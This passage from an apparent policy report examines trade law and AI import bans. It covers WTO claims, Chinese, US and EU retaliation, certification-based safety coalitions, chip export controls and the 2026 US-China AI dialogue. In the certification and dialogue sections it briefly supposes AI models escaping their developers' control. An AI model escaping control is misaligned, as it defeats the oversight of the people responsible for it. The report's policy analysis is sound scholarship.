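The GATT also allows complaints about lawful measures. In a "non-violation" claim, a member argues that it negotiated a benefit that another member's measure has since undercut, in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. The losing government may keep the measure but should offer an adjustment, such as compensation. Such claims are rare and seldom succeed, but the Biden administration proposed them as the remedy for countries that lose trade to security measures.

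*Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff 2023), by two former general counsels of the US Trade Representative's office, gives the fullest version of this idea. Members affected by a security measure could withdraw equivalent concessions almost at once, without a panel judging whether the security claim was genuine. Arbitrators would rule only on the amount. In one variant, the WTO's director-general would immediately appoint a panel, which would have 60 days to make a preliminary finding on the harm. In another, the governments would negotiate compensation for about 60 days, after which the injured member could retaliate without permission. A group of willing members could start the scheme among themselves, as the MPIA's members did.

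The plan's main attraction is speed. An ordinary case takes three to five years, and the defending government keeps the benefit of its measure in the meantime. Maruyama and Wolff also argue that the current rulings reward aggression. The United States lost a case over a label on Hong Kong goods but might have won if it had declared that hostilities existed with China. Large trading powers already retaliate without permission, so a rule would at least limit how much they retaliate. The drafting history offers some support for the plan. A working party wrote in January 1948 that a wartime security measure could comply fully with the planned trade charter and still entitle other countries to complain that it had nullified their benefits.

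The plan has four weaknesses, and AI makes two of them worse.

- Retaliation is worth little to a weak state. When Nicaragua challenged the American embargo in 1985, the two governments' trade had already stopped, so permission to suspend its own obligations would have been useless.
- The right would also belong to aggressors. If Ukraine banned a Russian chatbot, Russia could claim compensation from the country it had invaded. Maruyama and Wolff object to Russia's winning its transit case, but their own plan would not ask who was in the right.
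- Losses from an AI ban are hard to measure. Chinese carmakers sell almost nothing under their own brands in the United States, so a calculation from current trade would put their loss near zero, while one based on the market they might have won could run to billions. An open-weight model that people download free has no sales to count.
- A state that never listed the relevant service made no promise for a ban to undercut. A foreign chatbot company would have no claim there, under the old rules or the proposed ones.

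The plan would probably work fairly well for cars and cameras traded between large economies. It would work much less well for the chatbots and model files that governments most want to keep out, and it would let a rich state buy permission for protectionism. It might still be better than the present arrangement, in which the United States faces no legal consequences.

### China's tools

China wrote most of its retaliation laws after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. These laws threaten three kinds of loss.

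China can retaliate by restricting access to its market. Under rules from 2020, its commerce ministry can put foreign companies that harm China's security or discriminate against Chinese companies on an "unreliable entity list" and bar them from trading with or investing in China. The first entries, in 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon, over arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2025 the ministry added PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating it for boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. The Uyghur Act effectively requires American importers to avoid that cotton, so PVH could not satisfy both governments.

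The second threat is to companies and people who carry out foreign sanctions. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze their assets, refuse them visas and forbid transactions with them. It also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who applies a foreign government's discriminatory measures against them. In principle, a cloud provider that stopped hosting a Chinese model on US government orders could face a claim against its business in China. American AI companies with no business there are at little risk from either law.

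Export controls on minerals have wider effects, because nearly every electronics maker needs them. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after Washington had tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and a shortage of rare-earth magnets soon forced Ford to stop work at a plant in Chicago. Article XI of the GATT generally prohibits export bans, so China would need an exception for the 2024 ban, presumably the security exception, though it criticises how the United States uses it.

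China has also copied the exclusion measures. In May 2023 its cyberspace regulator said that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them.

In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services. The Chinese commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security and promised "all necessary measures" without naming any, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also condemned American sanctions on Chinese companies over the theft of trade secrets, and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue. Because the order covered only government purchases, China had little basis for a WTO complaint, but it could order its own agencies to stop using American AI.

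### American and European pressure

The United States uses tariffs against other countries' rules as well as their bans. Its main legal tool is Section 301, the statute behind the forced-labor tariffs of July 2026. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for any country whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office named nine European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American firms. One of them was the French AI developer Mistral, which was threatened with exclusion for reasons unrelated to what its models do.

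These threats have sometimes worked quickly. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The effect of American pressure on the EU's AI Act is less clear. The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but it also had its own reason to do so, because the technical standards were not ready. Even if a conduct-based ban would survive a WTO panel, it can become too expensive to keep when the complaining government bypasses the panel and retaliates directly.

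The EU created its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, after China blocked Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Coercion here means using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is its own to make. The European Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. The member states' governments then decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, and the EU tries to negotiate. The EU may restrict goods, services, investment, public contracts or intellectual property rights only after these steps.

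A tariff threat meant to weaken the AI Act fits well within the definition of economic coercion in the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. A ban on a European model would fit only if the banning government wanted the EU to change a policy. The EU bases the instrument on the international law of countermeasures, which allows a state to answer another's unlawful act. Critics reply that if the unlawful act is a breach of WTO rules, Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires the EU to bring the dispute to the WTO. The EU answers that coercion is a separate wrong, which is reasonable when the tariff is only threatened but less convincing once the other side has imposed it.

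### Does retaliation deter exclusion?

The clearest case of successful retaliation concerned an export control. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each side suspended its measure for a year.

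The decision to hold off listing DeepSeek, reportedly to avoid friction with Beijing, supports the same conclusion. According to Stan, a senior State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so the case for listing it was more than marginal. But the government still banned Chinese AI from its civilian agencies in October 2026, which weakens this evidence.

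Retaliation has a poorer record against import bans. The United States kept its connected-car rule through the truce with China and refused Polestar's application in June 2026. India has kept its bans on Chinese apps since 2020. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and two years later China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine. The Chinese embassy listed the Huawei ban among 14 grievances. Australia kept the ban and challenged the duties at the WTO, where both countries belonged to the MPIA. It then paused the cases while China reviewed the duties. China lifted those on barley in 2023 and those on wine in 2024.

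One reason is probably that a state can postpone an export control without much public notice, whereas lifting a ban on a product that voters believe is spying on them looks like surrender. The goods also differ. Australia found other buyers for much of its barley, but nobody could quickly replace China's rare earths. The deterrent therefore depends on a temporary advantage, which the United States is trying to end by paying for mines and refineries outside China.

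Public cases also give a biased sample. If a government quietly abandons a ban because it fears retaliation, outsiders rarely learn of it. The DeepSeek decision became known only because people familiar with it spoke to Reuters. Many of the missing cases probably involve small states, because a country that depends on American cloud services and Chinese minerals has reason to avoid offending either supplier, even when it has a sound safety case against one of their models.

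## Import restrictions as part of an international safety agreement

A country that acts alone to ban a foreign AI system mostly protects its own users, and may lose exports as a result. Some researchers want to use such bans to change how other countries regulate their developers. Under their proposal, a group of states would agree on safety rules, keep their markets open to one another, and close them to countries that don't enforce the rules.

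### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give the most detailed version. Their plan covers civilian AI, meaning everything outside the military and intelligence services, and would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards. For example, each country might have to license every model trained above a set amount of computation, the companies that train such models, and large data centres.
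2. They set up an International AI Organization, which checks whether a country has put the standards into its law and can enforce them. It certifies the country. National regulators still inspect the companies, though a country without the staff can ask the organization to do it.
3. Certified countries pass laws against importing or selling AI products whose supply chains involve uncertified countries.
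4. They may also refuse to sell specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, a country must have these trade laws in order to stay certified.

Members of most treaties would rather leave it to others to punish violations. The plan's final step addresses this by withdrawing the certificate of any member that let in uncertified AI, which would shut its companies out of the other members' markets. By the paper's own account, this also makes the arrangement fragile. If one very large market left, others might follow, and the group might have to fall back on voluntary enforcement.

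Certifying countries covers dangers that a product test would miss, because a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before it is sold abroad. This approach also limits spying. Inspectors who check a leading developer thoroughly would learn how it trains its models, so the proposal would leave the checking to the developer's own government.

The plan follows precedents in aviation, shipping and banking. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same international minimum. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022,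 although money laundering itself is hard to measure.

Aviation also shows that such a system can start without every great power. In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated the founding convention for civil aviation in about a month, but the Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on inspection and motives. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where inspectors can check it, and every powerful state wants fewer crashes. Trager and colleagues concede that powerful states share fewer interests on AI. Step 3 would also be hard to apply beyond obvious cases. Customs officers could turn away a car whose driving software comes from an uncertified country, but they couldn't recognise a medicine discovered with the help of an uncertified chatbot.

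### Two treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. South Korea, which exported both refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

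Countries had other reasons to join besides the trade ban. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund that richer members paid into covered much of the cost of new equipment. The treaty also let a non-member keep trading if the members found that it complied with the rules.

Members of CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, trade listed animals and plants only with permits, though they may accept equivalent documents from a non-member. In 1991, after Thailand failed to control its wildlife trade, the convention's standing committee recommended that members stop all trade in listed species with it. Thailand passed a stricter law the next year.

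No government has brought a WTO case against the trade provisions of either treaty. One reason is that nearly every possible complainant belongs to both, and a member would struggle to argue that a restriction it had agreed to was unjustified. The exemptions also gave non-members an easier solution than a lawsuit. The general exceptions would probably have covered both treaties anyway. During the ozone negotiations, a lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised that the planned restrictions could be lawful.

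A trade ban would be harder to enforce on AI than on ozone-depleting chemicals. Every tonne of imported CFCs had to be made in a factory and carried across a border, and smuggling was still profitable in the 1990s. An AI model has to cross a border only once, as a file, and anyone can then copy it.

A foreign AI model can be harder to identify than CFCs in a compressor, which a laboratory can detect, because a company can put its own name on the model. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with goods produced with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They had promised to consider banning these goods, but decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A ban on all goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

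Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few producers, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of them. But the largest CFC makers were developing substitutes they could sell instead. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and each government fears that complying would let the other get ahead.

### An invented example of the incentive

A coalition's import ban works only if refusing to comply costs the exporter more than complying does. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensing and testing its AI developers would cost an exporting country $14 billion a year, including sales lost to delays, and that its companies earn $4 billion a year in each of four importing countries.

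| Situation | Yearly loss if the exporter refuses | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One importer closes its market | $4 billion | $14 billion | Refuse |
| All four close their markets | $16 billion | $14 billion | Comply |
| Retaliation drives one of the four out | $12 billion | $14 billion | Refuse |
| All four stay, but a quarter of the earnings continue | $12 billion | $14 billion | Refuse |

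Retaliation breaks up the coalition in the third row. Suppose the exporter can do $8 billion of damage a year with tariffs and limits on minerals, and each importer values protection from unsafe AI at $3 billion. If the exporter directs all the damage at one country, that country is better off reopening its market, and the other three are then too small to matter. If the four agree in advance to share the loss, each bears only $2 billion and has reason to stay. A promise to compensate the target may therefore matter as much as the import ban. The certification plan also gives the target a reason to stay, since a country that reopened its market could no longer sell its own AI to the other three.

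The fourth row shows the effect of leaks in the ban. Customers may keep paying the excluded developers through foreign subsidiaries, or rent a downloaded model from a host abroad that shares its revenue with the developer. With four importers, the exporter complies only if it keeps less than one eighth of its earnings under the ban. Leaks also reduce the importers' protection. If it falls by a quarter, to $2.25 billion each, it barely covers their share of the losses from retaliation.

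The leak is a bigger problem for open-weight models (Case C) than the table suggests, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little in the importing countries even without a ban. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for free. American chatbot companies also have little to lose in China, since they hardly operate there. A mutual ban between the United States and China, the two largest producers, would therefore put little pressure on either. Most of the pressure would have to come from markets that both want, such as Europe, India and Southeast Asia.

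The example also leaves out gains and losses that have no price. A government benefits from safer AI at home, which offsets some of what it loses by complying. But a government that considers a lead in AI essential to its military may refuse to comply whatever the economic cost.

Coalitions can also offer rewards. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list the lack of an incentive to join among the main challenges for an international AI standards body, and suggest that shared access to advanced systems might be one. In the example, access to models or computing power worth $3 billion a year would persuade the exporter to comply even after one importer had left.

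### Later proposals rely on chips

Proposals to stop dangerous AI development altogether mostly restrict exports of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The institute thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present path. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025.

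The draft treats outsiders as follows:

- Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement.
- If necessary, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.
- If a country, inside or outside, appeared to be building superintelligence, members would ordinarily try trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans before any stronger action.
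- As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved.

Import bans would add little to an international AI safety agreement. A country could build superintelligence at home without exporting anything, so closing foreign markets to its products might come too late. Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical and come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. For models whose weights are already public, one proposed agreement would ban only large-scale retraining, because nobody can recall the models themselves.

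*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar tools for pausing large training runs, combining export controls with limits on chip production, licences, and hardware that stops working above a set amount of computation.

These proposals would use export controls against countries that stay out of an agreement. China already faces such controls from the United States and has not been offered an agreement that would lift them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, criticises "export controls and technological blockades". It argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading, may erode the lead of the countries that impose them, and make others less willing to cooperate on safety. It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. The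 Chinese government has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the certification proposal, led the report together, so it is not simply a statement of the official Chinese position. Some Chinese scientists have gone further towards conditional market access. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, said that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's rules meet global standards, as determined by an international audit. This is very close to certification, which suggests that the idea itself need not divide the two countries and that much would depend on who wrote the standards and ran the audits.

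### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Critics of exclusion fear that it will make an international safety agreement impossible. An excluded country may build its own market with its own safety rules, and other states would then have to choose between two blocs. Exclusion could also leave the importing country with less information about foreign models. Developers have a reason to show their models to foreign testers before release if passing a test lets them sell abroad, and an origin-based ban removes that reason. American testers can still download open-weight models, as they did with GLM-5.2, but they would need a Chinese company's cooperation to examine its closed models properly.

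The best available evidence is the talks between Washington and Beijing, which met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and agreed to resume them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for their insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

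China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, despite American accusations of distillation. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, which took place in the United States.

On 25 September, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical and promise another exchange in November. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.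 The American order against Chinese AI in civilian agencies came in October, after the dialogue was announced and before Bessent reported its launch.

So exclusion did not end the talks, but the measures in force were fairly mild, and a ban on all commercial use might have ended them. The talks have not produced much yet. The September texts commit the governments to exchange views and report incidents, but do not cover joint tests or market access. A channel for reporting incidents would be useful if a model got out of control, but it does not require either side to make its models safer.

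Holding the first dialogue within trade consultations lets officials offer market access in return for safety commitments, an exchange that a certification system needs. But it also lets them give up a safety measure in return for soybean purchases, and then neither side has much reason to believe that the measure was about safety.

The strongest objection to exclusion is the suspicion that it is protectionism. Just Security describes calling Chinese open models too risky while accepting American ones as protectionism behind a "smokescreen". It suggests a neutral international agency whose test results all governments would accept, and recommended that the United States use the September dialogue to invite China to help build it. A coalition could make its motives more credible by also refusing its own members' models when they fail the test.

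### Legal forms for a coalition

A coalition's import rules would still need to comply with WTO law, because countries outside it could challenge them. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the restrictions they propose are compatible with trade law at first sight. They think the restrictions would probably pass the necessity test, provided that these follow agreed standards and reduce the risk. This seems too optimistic about the chapeau. In *US–Shrimp*, the United States lost partly because it refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught it had protected turtles. A ban on all AI from uncertified countries would likewise exclude safe models. The coalition would need a way to admit them, such as letting the international organization inspect a willing company in an uncertified country.

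Import restrictions based on international standards would have some protection under the TBT Agreement if the organization that set the standards were open to all WTO members. However, a rule about whether the exporting country has a competent regulator fits the agreement poorly because it doesn't describe the product. The coalition could reduce this problem by setting an international test for models and using certification only to decide who performs the test.

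Under that design, certified countries would recognise one another's test results. A model that had passed in Japan could go on sale in Canada without a second test, while a model from an uncertified country would have to pass the same test in Canada first. The IEC already has a similar system for the electrical industry, in which laboratories review one another's work and participating countries may not demand duplicate tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues for deliberate overlap between countries' AI rules, partly because it would stop companies from seeking out a lenient regulator.

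For goods, the WTO's TBT Agreement urges members to negotiate agreements to recognize one another's tests. For services such as the chatbot in Case B, Article VII of the GATS allows recognition but requires members to give other interested countries an adequate chance to join or to negotiate a comparable deal. A coalition that turned away a country with equally good tests would breach that requirement.

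Recognition is easier to defend than a ban, but it puts less pressure on outsiders. In the invented example, suppose separate testing cost the exporter $1 billion a year in each of the four markets. Staying uncertified would then cost it $4 billion a year, much less than the $14 billion cost of complying, so its companies would pay for the extra tests and its government would change nothing at home.

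Members could also ask the WTO for a waiver, which suspends an obligation in exceptional circumstances. The closest precedent is the waiver for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel groups from funding wars by selling diamonds. Since 2003, participating countries have certified their rough diamonds as conflict-free and refused to trade them with countries outside the scheme. WTO members granted a waiver for these restrictions that year and have renewed it several times.

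A waiver removes most of the legal doubt, but like an authoritative interpretation it needs a three-quarters majority and, in practice, consensus. The diamond scheme got its waiver because hardly any government wanted to defend the trade in conflict diamonds. An AI coalition that left out China, India or the United States would therefore need that country's consent to its waiver. Because objections from two members could be enough to make even the ban on digital tariffs lapse, a waiver for AI seems unlikely without broad agreement on the standards.

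The UN Security Council could go further than the WTO. If it passed a binding resolution, the security exception in Article XXI(c) of the GATT would cover the trade measures members took to carry it out, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass laws and maintain border controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license its most capable developers, and could order sanctions against a country that sheltered a prohibited project.

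A coalition aimed at the United States or China cannot act through the UN Security Council, because either country could veto the measure. The Council would better suit an agreement that both countries lead, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because the two could then use it to bind countries that had never joined. Enforcement would still be difficult. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons.
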